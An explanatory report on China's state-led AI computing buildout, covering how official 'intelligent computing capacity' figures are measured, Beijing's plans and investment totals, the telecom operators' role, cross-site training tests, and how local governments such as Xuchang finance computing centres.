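# China's state-led buildout of AI computing capacity and the boom in domestic chip and server stocks

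## What is being built, and how is it counted?

China is building data centres to train and run artificial intelligence models on a larger scale than any country except the United States. State telecom operators, local governments and private cloud companies do most of the building under central government plans, and Chinese chipmakers supply a growing part of the hardware. Investors have bid up shares in the companies that make the chips and servers. The government reports the size of the buildout as a single figure, "intelligent computing capacity", which was 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026. To interpret that figure, readers need to know something about the equipment and how two government bodies calculate their totals.

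### The equipment and its builders

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend. Chinese sources often call one a "card". Manufacturers mount several accelerators in a server, operators stack the servers in racks, and a data centre supplies the racks with power, cooling and network links. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and five other government bodies, defines an intelligent computing centre (智算中心) as a facility that combines ordinary processors with accelerators to serve AI applications. The plan lists general-purpose data centres and supercomputing centres as separate types.

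In training, accelerators process a large body of data to adjust an AI model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the trained model for users. Models take in and produce text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and companies measure usage in tokens.

Training and inference need different centres. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a study by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), MIIT's think tank, puts pre-training, the first stage of training, at 90 to 99 percent of the computing used to train a large model. Pre-training a model with 100 billion parameters or more takes a cluster on the order of ten thousand high-end cards working as one machine. Alibaba used a cluster of that class to pre-train its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 36 trillion tokens. A centre of around 100 PFLOPS (0.1 EFLOPS), a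 tenth of that size or smaller, is enough to run a model with tens of billions of parameters or adapt it to one industry. Inference also depends less on arithmetic speed and more on memory and the speed of the links between chips, neither of which an EFLOPS figure measures.

The three state telecom operators each have a national network of sites. China Mobile runs a cluster in Harbin rated at 6.93 EFLOPS, which CAICT describes as the largest single cluster of any telecom operator in the world, and another very large centre in Hohhot. China Telecom's two main public centres are in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou, and China Unicom has a large one in Shanghai's Lingang district. Local governments have mostly built smaller centres, such as Wuhan's, which opened in May 2021 and has reached 400 PFLOPS. Among the private companies, Alibaba Cloud has designed its clusters to expand to 100,000 accelerators,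 Volcano Engine (the cloud business of ByteDance, TikTok's parent) has built in Inner Mongolia and Anhui, and Baidu has sites in Yangquan, Shenyang and Yancheng. By the end of June 2026 the country had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerators each, according to CGTN Japanese's *中国のAI向け計算能力が2185EFLOPSに到達 人型ロボットは世界の過半数に* (2026).

### Precision and peak capacity

One EFLOPS is a billion billion (10^18) calculations a second, or 1,000 PFLOPS. The figure means little without the numerical precision, which is how many binary digits the chip uses to store each number. According to CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), scientific computing often needs 64-bit numbers (FP64), graphics commonly uses 32-bit numbers (FP32), and 16-bit numbers (FP16) suit deep learning. Training mainly uses 32-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, while inference can often use 16 or 8 bits.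 Shorter numbers need less memory and circuitry, so the same chip can process more of them per second. On Nvidia's H100, a 2022 accelerator that analysts often use for comparison, going from 16 to 8 bits doubles the rated speed.

Chipmakers can double the rating again by quoting a "sparse" speed, which applies only when half of the numbers in a model are zeros, arranged in a pattern that lets the chip skip them. The "dense" speed doesn't depend on these zeros and is the safer guide to most training work.

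Either way, the rating is a peak figure for what the chips could compute if they ran at full speed all the time. Real clusters lose time to loading data, scheduling and, above all, communication, because thousands of chips have to exchange results before any of them can continue. Engineers measure training efficiency as model FLOPS utilisation, the calculations achieved divided by the theoretical maximum. CAICT's survey of Chinese practice found generally low values, with 40 to 50 percent counting as fairly good. At that rate, a cluster with a peak of 10 EFLOPS would deliver 4 to 5 EFLOPS of training, and only while it had a training job to run. Peak capacity also includes, in full, accelerators that nobody has rented.

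### The official series

The current series starts with 788 EFLOPS at the end of June 2025. Xiong Jijun, a vice-minister of MIIT, gave that figure at a conference in Datong on 23 August 2025 (Huanqiu, *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS*, 2025). The year-end figure comes from a different body, the National Data Administration (NDA), which oversees data policy and the national computing network. Its annual report on digital development, published on 8 June 2026, gave 1.59 million PFLOPS, or 1,590 EFLOPS (高, *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, Xinhua, 2026).

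The other three figures are MIIT's. Vice-minister Zhang Yunming announced the end-of-March figure, 1,882 EFLOPS, on 21 April (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026). Ministry spokesman Xie Cun gave the June figure on 20 July (Lin and Zhang, *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*, 2026) and the September figure on 20 October. ITHome's *工信部：我国已建成 5G 基站 525.4 万座，千兆光网 10G PON 端口达 3340 万个* (2026) takes the September figure from the official transcript. MIIT repeated the September figure in a release on 24 November.

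| End of | Capacity (EFLOPS) | Announced by | Precision stated | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | MIIT | FP16, in CAICT's report | Huanqiu |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | NDA | FP16 | 高 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT | None | Xinhua Daily Telegraph |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT | None | Lin and Zhang |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | MIIT | None | ITHome |

Reports of MIIT's 2026 announcements do not state the precision at which capacity is measured, but the whole series can reasonably be read as 16-bit. The ministry put growth in the year to June 2026 at 177 percent, and 2,185 is 177 percent more than 788, the figure that CAICT labels FP16. Neither MIIT nor the NDA has said in these announcements whether it counts dense or sparse speeds.

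The coverage of the national total is less clear. The glossary of the 2023 action plan defines computing power as a property of data centre servers, which leaves out phones and personal computers. Huanqiu reports the 788 EFLOPS alongside 10.85 million standard racks in centres "in use", which suggests that the total excludes unfinished centres. Some local figures include centres still under construction, such as CAICT's figure of more than 62 EFLOPS for Shenzhen in March 2025. The announcements do not specify whether the national total includes every cluster that an internet company runs for its own use.

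The NDA and MIIT have also not explained how they count capacity they cannot observe directly. Global Times (2026) reported that the NDA's platform monitored 1,129 facilities at the end of 2025. By the end of July 2026, the monitored capacity had reached 1,450 EFLOPS, about 59 percent of the NDA's national total. UDN's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026) reported that MIIT's own platform for linking computing centres had gathered only 362 EFLOPS by the end of September, or 14 percent of the ministry's total. The rest must come from operators' reports or estimates. In 2021, CAICT estimated the world's AI computing capacity from six years of accelerator shipments, multiplying each year's number by the average speed of that year's chips. This method would also count chips that sat in a warehouse or were retired early. It is unknown whether the current national figure still relies on any part of it.

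The figure of 2,450 EFLOPS is for the end of July 2026, although it has also circulated for June. An NDA official gave it, in FP16, on 29 August, according to Xinhua's *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026). *Inner Mongolia flexing green computing, AI biz strengths* (Li and Yuan, 2026) had reported the same number and date two days earlier. The confusion probably comes from a speech on 28 August. Internet Info Agency (2026), a minor news site, quotes Hu Jianbo, director of the National Institute of Data Development, as giving 2.4 million PFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS) for the end of June, 50.9 percent more than at the end of 2025. That percentage matches the NDA's year-end figure exactly, so the quotation is credible despite its source.

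The official counts for June 2026 therefore differ by about 10 percent, with 2,185 EFLOPS from MIIT and about 2,400 from the data administration's side. This affects the table because its December figure is the only one that did not come from MIIT. The ministry's growth rate of 146 percent for the year to September 2026 implies about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025. The NDA's December figure is 536 EFLOPS higher, compared with increases of 292 in the next quarter and 303 in the one after that. Some of the jump may be real, but if the NDA's count was already 10 percent above MIIT's in December, the comparable figure would have been nearer 1,450 and growth would look much smoother. Comparing MIIT's figures only with each other, such as June with June, avoids the problem.

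Comparisons with figures from before 2025 are even less reliable. Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) cites MIIT for a national total of 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, of which 90 were intelligent computing. Six months later, the ministry's figure for intelligent computing was 788 EFLOPS. Construction alone could not have increased capacity almost ninefold in half a year, and the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur put China's intelligent computing at 725.3 EFLOPS in 2024, according to Huanqiu's *智能算力规模增长超七成释放啥信号* (2025). This suggests that the ministry's measure changed, most likely from 32-bit to 16-bit equivalents, since CAICT had converted its AI figures to FP32 in 2021. MIIT's target for 2025, 300 EFLOPS in total with 35 percent of it intelligent, also uses the older measure, so comparing it with the 788 EFLOPS figure would wrongly suggest that China beat the target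 many times over.

### What 2,592 EFLOPS amounts to

The H100 has a dense 16-bit peak of about 1 PFLOPS. Since 2,592 EFLOPS is 2,592,000 PFLOPS, the official capacity equals the peak of about 2.6 million H100s. The answer depends on the assumption about precision:

- If the total counts dense 16-bit speeds, it equals about 2.6 million H100s.
- If it counts sparse 16-bit or dense 8-bit speeds, at about 2 PFLOPS per H100, it equals about 1.3 million.
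- If it counts sparse 8-bit speeds, at about 4 PFLOPS per H100, it equals about 650,000.

The FP16 label makes the 8-bit readings unlikely. The total could still include sparse 16-bit ratings, because operators may well have copied the larger number from the data sheet for some chips. About 2.6 million is therefore best treated as the upper end of the range.

An H100 equivalent measures computing speed, and the number of physical chips is almost certainly higher. IDC figures cited by CAICT put the Chinese market at more than 2.7 million accelerators in 2024 alone. Even if those cards had supplied all 788 EFLOPS of mid-2025 capacity, each would have averaged less than 0.3 PFLOPS, under a third of an H100's peak, and the stock also included cards from other years. By the same conversion, China Mobile's Harbin cluster equals about 6,900 H100s and Wuhan's municipal centre about 400. Lichuan,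 a small mountain city in Hubei that Global Times presents as a local success, has a centre with about 150 PFLOPS, equal to 150 H100s.

Comparing computing figures measured at different precisions can be badly misleading. 陳's *南華早報：中國工信部公布最新智能算力數字驚人！高出預估6000多倍* reports that the *South China Morning Post* calculated that the March figure was more than 6,000 times the computing power of the Chinese machines on the TOP500 list of supercomputers. Some experts suspected a hidden "dark pool" of capacity, but mismatched units explain most of the gap. The TOP500 ranks machines by their speed on a 64-bit test, and Jack Dongarra, a Turing Award winner, pointed out in the same coverage that figures for AI computing usually run higher than those for general computing. China has also stopped submitting its best machines to the list.

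### The growth that the 2030 target implies

MIIT's five-year plan for its sector sets a goal of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, according to ServerNews, which cites the *South China Morning Post*. That is 3.78 times the capacity in September 2026. If the deadline is the end of 2030, capacity must grow by about 37 percent a year to meet it. If the deadline is the start of 2030, the required rate is about 51 percent. Both rates are well below the 146 percent growth in the year to September 2026.

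The slowdown is only in percentage terms. The target requires an average of about 1,700 EFLOPS of net new capacity a year for four more years, slightly more than the roughly 1,540 that China added in the year to September 2026. Operators will also have to replace ageing chips. Faster chips should make the target easier to meet, since each new generation delivers more EFLOPS per card.

Liu Wenqiang, vice-president of the China Center for Information Industry Development, forecast in November 2026 that China's intelligent computing capacity would approach 10,000 EFLOPS by 2030, and that inference, or running finished models for users, would take 85 percent of it, according to Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*. Memory and bandwidth often limit inference, so two centres with the same official rating can produce very different numbers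 of tokens.

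## What has Beijing planned, and who carries it out?

The 9,800 EFLOPS target is the latest figure in a series of central programmes that began in 2021. Most of these programmes specify where companies should build and how the sites should connect, but leave them to fund construction. Three agencies lead the work. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, designates the main sites and oversees the National Data Administration. MIIT regulates the telecom operators and sets capacity targets. The Ministry of Science and Technology guides a separate network of supercomputing centres.

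### The central programmes

"East Data, West Computing" came first. The programme, which planners set out in 2021 and launched in February 2022, aims to process data from the crowded east at centres in the west. In an October 2026 article translated by Ginger River Review, the network engineer Liu Yunjie counts eight national computing hubs and ten data-centre clusters across 14 provinces. The hubs include Inner Mongolia, Guizhou and Gansu in the west and the regions around Beijing and Guangzhou in the east.

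The programme works mainly by designating hubs, and builders have followed those designations. People's Daily (2026) reports that the eight hubs held more than 80 percent of the country's intelligent computing capacity by the end of March 2026. Qingyang, in Gansu, had no large data centre building when it won hub status in 2021. It finished 2025 with more than 110 EFLOPS and expects to pass 200 by the end of 2026.

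The 2023 action plan added national capacity targets for 2025. At the end of 2023, a further policy document covered the national computing network, a project to connect data centres and route work among them. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2025), a white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, quotes the document's central instruction to "explore" ways of scheduling work across centres with different owners, chips and locations. That wording encourages experiments without requiring anyone to join. In 2025, companies and research institutes could apply through an MIIT campaign for subsidies and other support to develop 22 computing technologies, according to CSET's translation, *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025).

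The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, ranks above any ministry document but is much less specific. Schaefer (2026), in *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments from Stanford's DigiChina project, highlights two instructions on data centres: to keep building the national network, so that computing jobs reach underused sites, and to "coordinate the layout and orderly construction" of new centres, which takes some siting decisions back from local officials. Paul Triolo, in the same collection, adds that the plan supports government purchases of computing services and the leasing of computing capacity, but only "explores" very large clusters. The government's 2026 work report went further, making such clusters a national priority, according to ECNS's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026).

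In April 2026 the leadership made the computing network one of "six networks" of national infrastructure, alongside water, power grids, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) describes the resulting layout as "8+10+3", meaning the eight hubs, the ten clusters, and three zones that coordinate computing with electricity supply. A month later Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang toured centres in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia and called for stronger central planning and "orderly development", as reported in Xinhua's *Chinese vice-premier calls for accelerating national integrated computing network* (2026).

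MIIT's plan for the information and communications sector, officially published on 14 September 2026, contains the firmest numbers. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports 9,800 EFLOPS of computing capacity and 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) of cumulative investment by the end of 2030. Reaching that capacity would require growth of about 40 percent a year from the June 2026 level of 2,185 EFLOPS, or about 37 percent from the higher September level. The government wants single clusters of up to 100,000 accelerators for the most demanding projects, according to Exame (2026).

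The Party Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, then issued guidelines in October on "new quality productive forces", the official term for growth driven by technology. Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) reports that the guidelines include building the computing network among several items, alongside a national blockchain network, which gives the project the backing of the country's highest authorities. Neither Xinhua nor Ginger River Review reports a budget or capacity figure from the guidelines.

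The November 2026 roadmap for communications networks, from MIIT, the NDRC and the internet regulator, is more practical. Global Times reports that under the roadmap, China will build 400 and 800 gigabit-per-second (Gbps) links between the hubs and areas of high demand, and set up a single national platform to monitor and schedule computing. Companies will get support for the "orderly" development of clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators. Links of 1.6 terabits per second, twice as fast as the 800 Gbps links, are planned only for trials.

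### Three investment totals

Readers often confuse three large investment figures from these plans. The first is about 2 trillion yuan for data centres over five years. Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) attributes it to unnamed people familiar with the matter, who described a draft plan by the NDRC and other agencies. Reuters, relaying the report, notes that the discussions were at an early stage and that details could change, including a requirement to buy at least 80 percent of the technology from local suppliers. The second figure is MIIT's 3.8 trillion.

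The third figure is 4 trillion yuan. HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年* attributes it to Guo Mingjun, who heads the computing economy division at the NDRC's State Information Center, citing a state television report of 9 August. Guo expects most of the money to be "social investment", the usual term for funding from outside the government.

| Amount (yuan) | What it covers | Who would spend it | Status | Reported by |
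|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 trillion over five years | Data centres and the connections between them | State firms would operate most of the centres | Early draft, from unnamed sources | Bloomberg Law, Reuters |
| 3.8 trillion, 2026–30 | Information infrastructure: data centres, networks and other processing | No division reported | Official MIIT plan | China Daily, Exame |
| 4 trillion, 2026–30 | New direct investment in the computing network | Mainly investors outside the government | Official's estimate | HK01 |

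The three totals overlap, so adding them to get 9.8 trillion yuan would count the same assets several times. For example, if China Mobile opens a data centre in Inner Mongolia in 2028 at a cost of one billion yuan, all three totals could include it. The computing network seems to be part of information infrastructure, yet Guo's estimate for the network is larger than MIIT's for information infrastructure as a whole. His figure must either include things that MIIT leaves out or rest on more generous assumptions. It may include power supply, since he lists the coordination of computing and electricity among the opportunities for investors.

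The central government has not promised to pay any of these three sums. The 3.8 trillion and the 4 trillion are what companies and governments together might spend, and much of the local share depends on bonds and borrowing. Reuters compares the draft with the more than $700 billion that big American technology companies expected to spend in 2026. The draft averages about $59 billion a year, but the two figures may not be comparable because the reports don't make clear whether the draft counts private Chinese spending. Alibaba alone has set aside 380 billion yuan for computing and AI infrastructure, according to Exame.

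### The state telecom operators

Beijing relies mainly on China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom to carry out these plans. They own both data centres and the long-distance fibre that connects them. Under the draft that Bloomberg described, state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the new centres and make sure that they connect. Neither the draft nor MIIT's plan, as reported, divides its total among the operators.

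China Mobile is building gigawatt-scale AI data centres and parks. Its general manager, Chen Yangfan, says the company's priorities are linking different kinds of chips, scheduling across regions and providing AI model services, China Daily reports. According to People's Daily, the company's branch in Hubei province has 27 city-level data centres and 42 computing sites in operation or under construction. The branch also takes in idle capacity from other owners and rents the pool to AI start-ups that cannot afford their own machines.

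China Telecom's scheduling platform, Xirang, now also operates in Guizhou. The team that brought it there told Huanqiu that it had opened direct lines from Guizhou to 24 cities, whereas most data leaving the province once had to pass through Chengdu or Guangzhou. A new cable via Guilin cut the delay to Guangzhou by 33 percent. In the hub around Guangzhou, China Telecom has started up a domestic cluster of ten thousand accelerators. Liu Zhijun, who is responsible for planning the operator's data centres there, told state television that the cluster could cut the time needed to train a trillion-parameter model from a year to about six months, HK01 reports.

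China Unicom has also worked on the connections. Together with China Telecom and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, it announced that it had trained a model on a mix of chips 1,500 kilometres apart. Zhou and colleagues complain that Chinese organisations publicise such trials widely but publish few details.

The Ministry of Science and Technology also has a supercomputing network, which offers researchers and small companies more than 200,000 GPUs, ECNS reports. Its core site in Zhengzhou, where the server maker Sugon supplies the machines, had 60,000 accelerators in April 2026. By August it had a cluster of 100,000, which state television called the first of that size to use only Chinese hardware. The single national platform in the November roadmap would have to bring together this network, the MIIT and National Data Administration platforms, and the operators' own systems.

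### How the network would place a job

Unlike a power grid, which moves electricity, a computing network sends a customer's data and programs to a distant centre, which runs the job and returns the results. Zhang Huawei, product manager of China Mobile's scheduling platform, told People's Daily that the planner considers a job's urgency, its budget and the type of chip it needs. Zhang's account and the design by Zhou and colleagues together suggest the following procedure for a company that wants to adapt an AI model to its own data.

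1. Each data centre joins the network in advance. It connects to the long-distance fibre and installs software that reports its free accelerators, accepts jobs and meters their use.
2. The company submits the job, with the model, the data, the number of accelerators and any limits on time or cost. The scheduler turns this into separate needs for computing, storage and network speed.
3. The scheduler decides how near the centre has to be. Remote surgery needs an immediate response, while model training and film rendering can wait in a queue far away.
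4. It looks for centres with enough free accelerators of a suitable type, and drops those with too little storage or too slow a link. If no single centre is large enough, it can split the job between two.
5. It selects software that fits the chips at the chosen centre, copies the data there and reserves a network path.
6. The centre runs the job and returns the result. The platform records the use and divides the payment.

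Most of what exists today falls well short of step 4. Zhou and colleagues describe the typical Chinese "scheduling platform" of 2025 as an online shop that lists prices and introduces buyers to sellers but cannot dispatch jobs. China Daily reports that the national service platform had attracted more than 10,000 business users and listed over 2,000 computing products by September 2026, but neither figure measures how many jobs the platform has moved.

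Monitoring of computing centres has advanced further than the dispatch of work to them. The National Data Administration's trial system can monitor a centre's load without having the right to send it work. The system covered 1,370 EFLOPS, about 72 percent of national capacity, when People's Daily reported on it at the start of June. In early August, state television put the share at more than 60 percent, HK01 reports, slightly above what the totals for the end of July imply.

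### Speed, delay, chips and data

The job in step 5 may involve a lot of data. The Guizhou team told Huanqiu that a company near Guangzhou could send a petabyte (a million gigabytes) to Guizhou in a few minutes. At 800 Gbps, the faster of the two standard links in the November roadmap, that would take almost three hours. Sending it in five minutes would require about 27,000 Gbps, or more than 30 such links. A cable with many fibres may have that much capacity in total, but few customers could rent all of it. An ordinary 1 Gbps business line would take three months, so companies with very large data sets may prefer to ship disks or to run the computation where the data already is.

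Lost data slows a link further. Data travels in small units called packets, and Liu reports experiments on conventional networks in which transmission efficiency halved when more than 0.5 percent of packets were lost. Efficiency fell almost to zero when losses exceeded 1 percent. This is his main argument for dedicated links between computing centres.

Higher data rates do not remove the delay between distant hubs. Light covers about 200 kilometres of glass fibre in a millisecond, so a signal needs at least 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres. The eight hubs are now within 20 milliseconds of one another, according to Huanqiu, which leaves limited room for improvement. Chatbot users would not notice a 20-millisecond delay, but training is more sensitive, because some of its exchanges need a response within microseconds and have to stay inside one server.

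Incompatible chips may be a harder problem than distance. Chinese accelerators have several designs, each with its own software, and a program written for one often needs changes to run on another. A national standards committee has issued nine technical documents so that platforms can at least recognise and manage all of them. Careful engineering can also combine different chips in one job. Zhou and colleagues added four accelerators from the Chinese company Iluvatar to 24 of Nvidia's and report that throughput per card was 95 percent of that in an all-Nvidia cluster. Specialists prepared that small test, whereas a scheduler would have to achieve the same result with customers' own code.

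Zhou and colleagues found that companies are reluctant to send data to public clouds, partly because they do not trust machines that belong to others. According to Zhang, the industry also has yet to work out who should dispatch jobs and how the participants should share the income. An operator that runs a scheduling platform and also sells its own capacity has a reason to fill its own racks first.

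### Training across 2,000 kilometres

In an article published on 16 October 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, Liu Yunjie reports that Chinese tests of training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart reached 98 percent of the efficiency of a single cluster. He proposes using good networks to compensate for a shortage of advanced chips, and joining the country's centres into "one immense supercomputer".

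Liu is chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories, and the figure probably comes from the experiments that Zhou and colleagues ran there in 2025. They trained a model with 101 billion parameters on 24 Nvidia H20s, a slower accelerator made for the Chinese market. They split the model's layers into six consecutive stages and gave each stage four accelerators. Each stage passes its intermediate results to the next, so with some stages at one site and the rest at another, only the traffic between two neighbouring stages has to cross the link between the sites. In the experiments, that link ran over more than 2,000 kilometres of fibre.

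The team measured how many tokens each accelerator processed per second at one site and then across two. "Efficiency" is the two-site rate divided by the one-site rate.

| Setup | One site (tokens per second) | Two sites (tokens per second) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 337 | 299 | 88.75% |
| Accelerators compute while data travels | 337 | 318 | 94.26% |
| Larger batches | 415 | 407 | 97.95% |

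The last improvement came from raising the batch, the number of text samples the model processes before it updates its parameters, from 30 to 128. Distance added about four seconds to each round in both of the last two setups, but rounds with the larger batch lasted 215 seconds instead of 64, so the delay mattered less. Using a larger batch is a legitimate technique, and the result is credible for the conditions of the test. It means that distance slowed the cluster very little, not that the chips ran at 98 percent of their peak speed.

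Liu's figure, however, applies to a fast, protected connection. When other traffic shared the link, throughput fell by 60 percent from the basic two-site level. Equipment that reserved capacity for the training job reduced that loss to under 3 percent. On a link of only 0.4 Gbps, throughput fell by 63 percent. China would have to provide a fast, protected connection for every pair of centres that trains together.

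The larger doubt is whether this would work at full scale, since pre-training a leading model takes on the order of 10,000 high-end accelerators by CAICT's estimate, about 400 times as many as in the test. If engineers arranged them in the same groups of 24, each group would need its own share of the link. In the test, 0.4 Gbps was too little for one group. Even at 1 Gbps each, more than 400 groups would fill one of the new 400 Gbps links. Faster chips would need more bandwidth, because they finish each step sooner and leave less time to transfer data while they compute. A fault at either site, or on the line between them, could also stop the whole job.

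Zhou and colleagues have a more modest use in mind than Liu does. Their system is for companies that want to adapt an existing model, which might occupy a few dozen accelerators for three days. Their tests are at about the right scale for that work, and spare capacity in a distant centre could well be useful for it. They expect developers of the largest models to keep their accelerators in one building if they can, and otherwise in the same city with the same type of chip.

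## How do local governments pay for computing centres?

Beijing's plans designate sites and set targets, but a city or county that wants its own computing centre has to raise most of the money. Local governments can borrow for construction, either directly or through companies they own, and add smaller subsidies for the operator or its customers. These funding methods differ mainly in who has to repay and what the recipient must do in return.

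| Tool | Who provides the money | Who owes it | When it arrives | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special-purpose bond | Investors in local government bonds | The government, which relies on the project's income | As construction advances | Spend it on the approved project and hand over the income |
| Financing vehicle's own funds | The vehicle, often from earlier borrowing | The vehicle | At the start | Build and usually run the centre |
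| Government investment fund | The government, often with other investors | Nobody owes a fixed sum | When the fund invests | Give the fund a stake |
| Bank loan | A bank | The company that signs the contract | Under the loan contract | Repay on schedule, with interest |
| Cheap land | The government, by giving up income | Nobody | Before construction | Build the agreed project |
| Construction grant | The local budget | Nobody | After officials assess the project | Meet the criteria for investment or capacity |
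| Compute voucher | The local budget | Nobody | When a user rents computing | Rent from an eligible supplier |
| Electricity discount | Provinces, according to second-hand reports | Nobody | While the centre runs | Operate a large centre with domestic chips |

### Money for construction

A special-purpose bond is meant for a project that will earn enough to repay it. The national quota for new special-purpose bonds is 4.4 trillion yuan in 2026, according to 曹 (2026) in *地方政府专项债券2026年上半年发行情况及展望*. Computing centres compete with all other types of major projects for this quota, part of which goes to refinancing hidden local debt and settling overdue bills.

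Local government financing vehicles, the companies that borrow and build on a government's behalf, have less room to borrow and spend than they used to. China's stock exchanges, the interbank market and the NDRC all tightened the rules for their bonds in 2026, according to S&P Global (China) Ratings (2026). In the first half of the year, the vehicles repaid bondholders more than they raised from new bonds. Falling land sales have also left local governments less able to pay what they owe the vehicles.

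Through an investment fund, a government buys a share in a company or project instead of lending to it, so there is no fixed repayment date. If the centre fails, the fund loses its stake. 张 and 徐 (2026) report that Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, has a 2-billion-yuan guidance fund and had placed 1.085 billion yuan of it by June 2026, mainly in power and computing infrastructure. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has set up a 3-billion-yuan fund for computing, AI and data trading, according to 廉 (2026).

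Cheap land is the hardest of these subsidies to measure, since a low price rarely appears in a budget as spending. It may also matter less for a computing centre than for a factory. In the Xuchang project described below, land cost 1.86 million yuan out of a total of 610 million, so a free site would have saved only 0.3 percent.

Direct construction grants can be small. On 13 June 2025, Chongqing's Yuzhong District Government (2025) offered a one-time payment of up to 2 million yuan to companies that invest in computing facilities or scheduling platforms. Officials set the amount based on the size of the investment, jobs, revenue, the number of firms served and computing capacity. A company must therefore commit its own money first, without knowing how much it will get back.

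### Money for running and using a centre

Compute vouchers pay part of a customer's computing bill. In Jiangsu province, Yangzhou's scheme covered 30 percent of a user's actual spending, up to 2 million yuan a year (现代快报, 2024). Wuxi, in the same province, set aside 50 million yuan a year, and Guizhou's vouchers for 2024 included 100 million yuan in cash. Researchers can benefit as well as companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese cities offer subsidies to boost access to the computing power needed*.

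The amounts have since diverged. *Outlook Weekly*, a magazine of the state news agency Xinhua, surveyed the schemes in *警惕算力招商内卷* (2026), published on 2 May. One southern city offered each user up to 10 million yuan a year, while a provincial capital in the north-east capped support at 1 million. Some of the largest cities in the Yangtze River Delta paid half of the bill, and in some places users could combine local support with funding from another level of government. Hohhot budgets 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million for compute vouchers and 20 million for vouchers for using AI models, 廉 reports.

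Electricity discounts go to the operators of computing centres. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia cut power costs by up to 50 percent for large centres that use domestic chips. Tao does not name a local order or a tariff, so it is unclear how many centres get the full discount or who covers the difference. Tao also describes newer guidelines that require any data centre with government support to use only domestic chips, and projects still under construction to replace foreign ones. If officials enforce that rule strictly, the discounts will not affect which chips supported centres use.

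### From approval to customers in Xuchang

Xuchang, a city in Henan province, is a rare case where the funding of a single project can be traced. Its finance bureau, 许昌市财政局 (2025), published the full financing plan for an "edge cloud" centre, which serves nearby users. The plan was for 600 racks and about 7,500 servers in a four-storey building of prefabricated modules. The centre is mostly a general-purpose cloud facility. Its equipment list includes only 20 hosts with GPUs, which together cost 11.5 million yuan, or about 2 percent of the budget. Although this hardware is not typical of centres built specifically for AI, the method of finance is relevant to them. *For China's Local Governments, AI Won't Replace Real Estate* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that local governments also use special bonds for AI centres.

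The builder is a digital-economy company that the city founded in September 2021 and owns through its investment group. Companies with unresolved hidden debts from their time as financing vehicles cannot apply for this bond money, and the bureau certified that the builder was not one of them. In 2023 a district planning office approved the feasibility study, including the cost and the sources of funds. It later approved a revised version.

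The total cost of 610 million yuan (about $91 million) came from three sources:

- Special-purpose bonds supplied 384.64 million, or 63 percent.
- Postal Savings Bank lent 120 million, or 20 percent, to a subsidiary of the builder.
- The builder was to put in 105.36 million, or 17 percent, itself.

Project owners in China have to provide a minimum share of a project's cost as capital. Xuchang reached 20.55 percent by counting 20 million yuan of the bond money as capital. The bureau states elsewhere in the same document that the bonds will not be used as capital.

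Three issues of 15-year bonds between 16 July and 25 September 2024 raised 358 million yuan at interest rates below 2.5 percent. In December the city added 26.64 million yuan originally raised for other uses in 2018 and 2020. The builder could draw on the funds only by applying to the finance bureau as work progressed. Construction was due to run from July 2024 to June 2025, so well over half of the budget was available within three months of the planned start.

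Repayment is much slower. The bonds issued in 2024 require only interest payments for the first five years, and three-quarters of their principal is due in years 11 to 15.

| Years after the first bond issue | Bond payments (million yuan) | Loan payments (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 67 | 68 |
| 6–10 | 127 | 82 |
| 11–15 | 290 | 0 |
| Total, with interest | 484 | 150 |

The heaviest payments therefore come when the original servers will probably be long obsolete. Any replacements would need money of their own.

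The bondholders also have a stronger claim than the bank. The builder passes the centre's income to the city's finance bureau, which pays the bondholders through the higher levels of government. If the income falls short, the finance authorities can withhold other budget money to make the payments. The bank has no such backing. The builder repays the bank's loan from the income left after the bond payments, and if that is too little, it must use other income or sell assets.

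The city forecast revenue of 2.98 billion yuan over 14 years, or about 213 million a year. Before running costs, the 14-year total is nearly five times the total debt payments. The city expected most of the revenue to come from renting out cloud services, which cost 440 million to set up and would bring in an average of 167 million a year. At that rate, cloud revenue would match the set-up cost in under three years.

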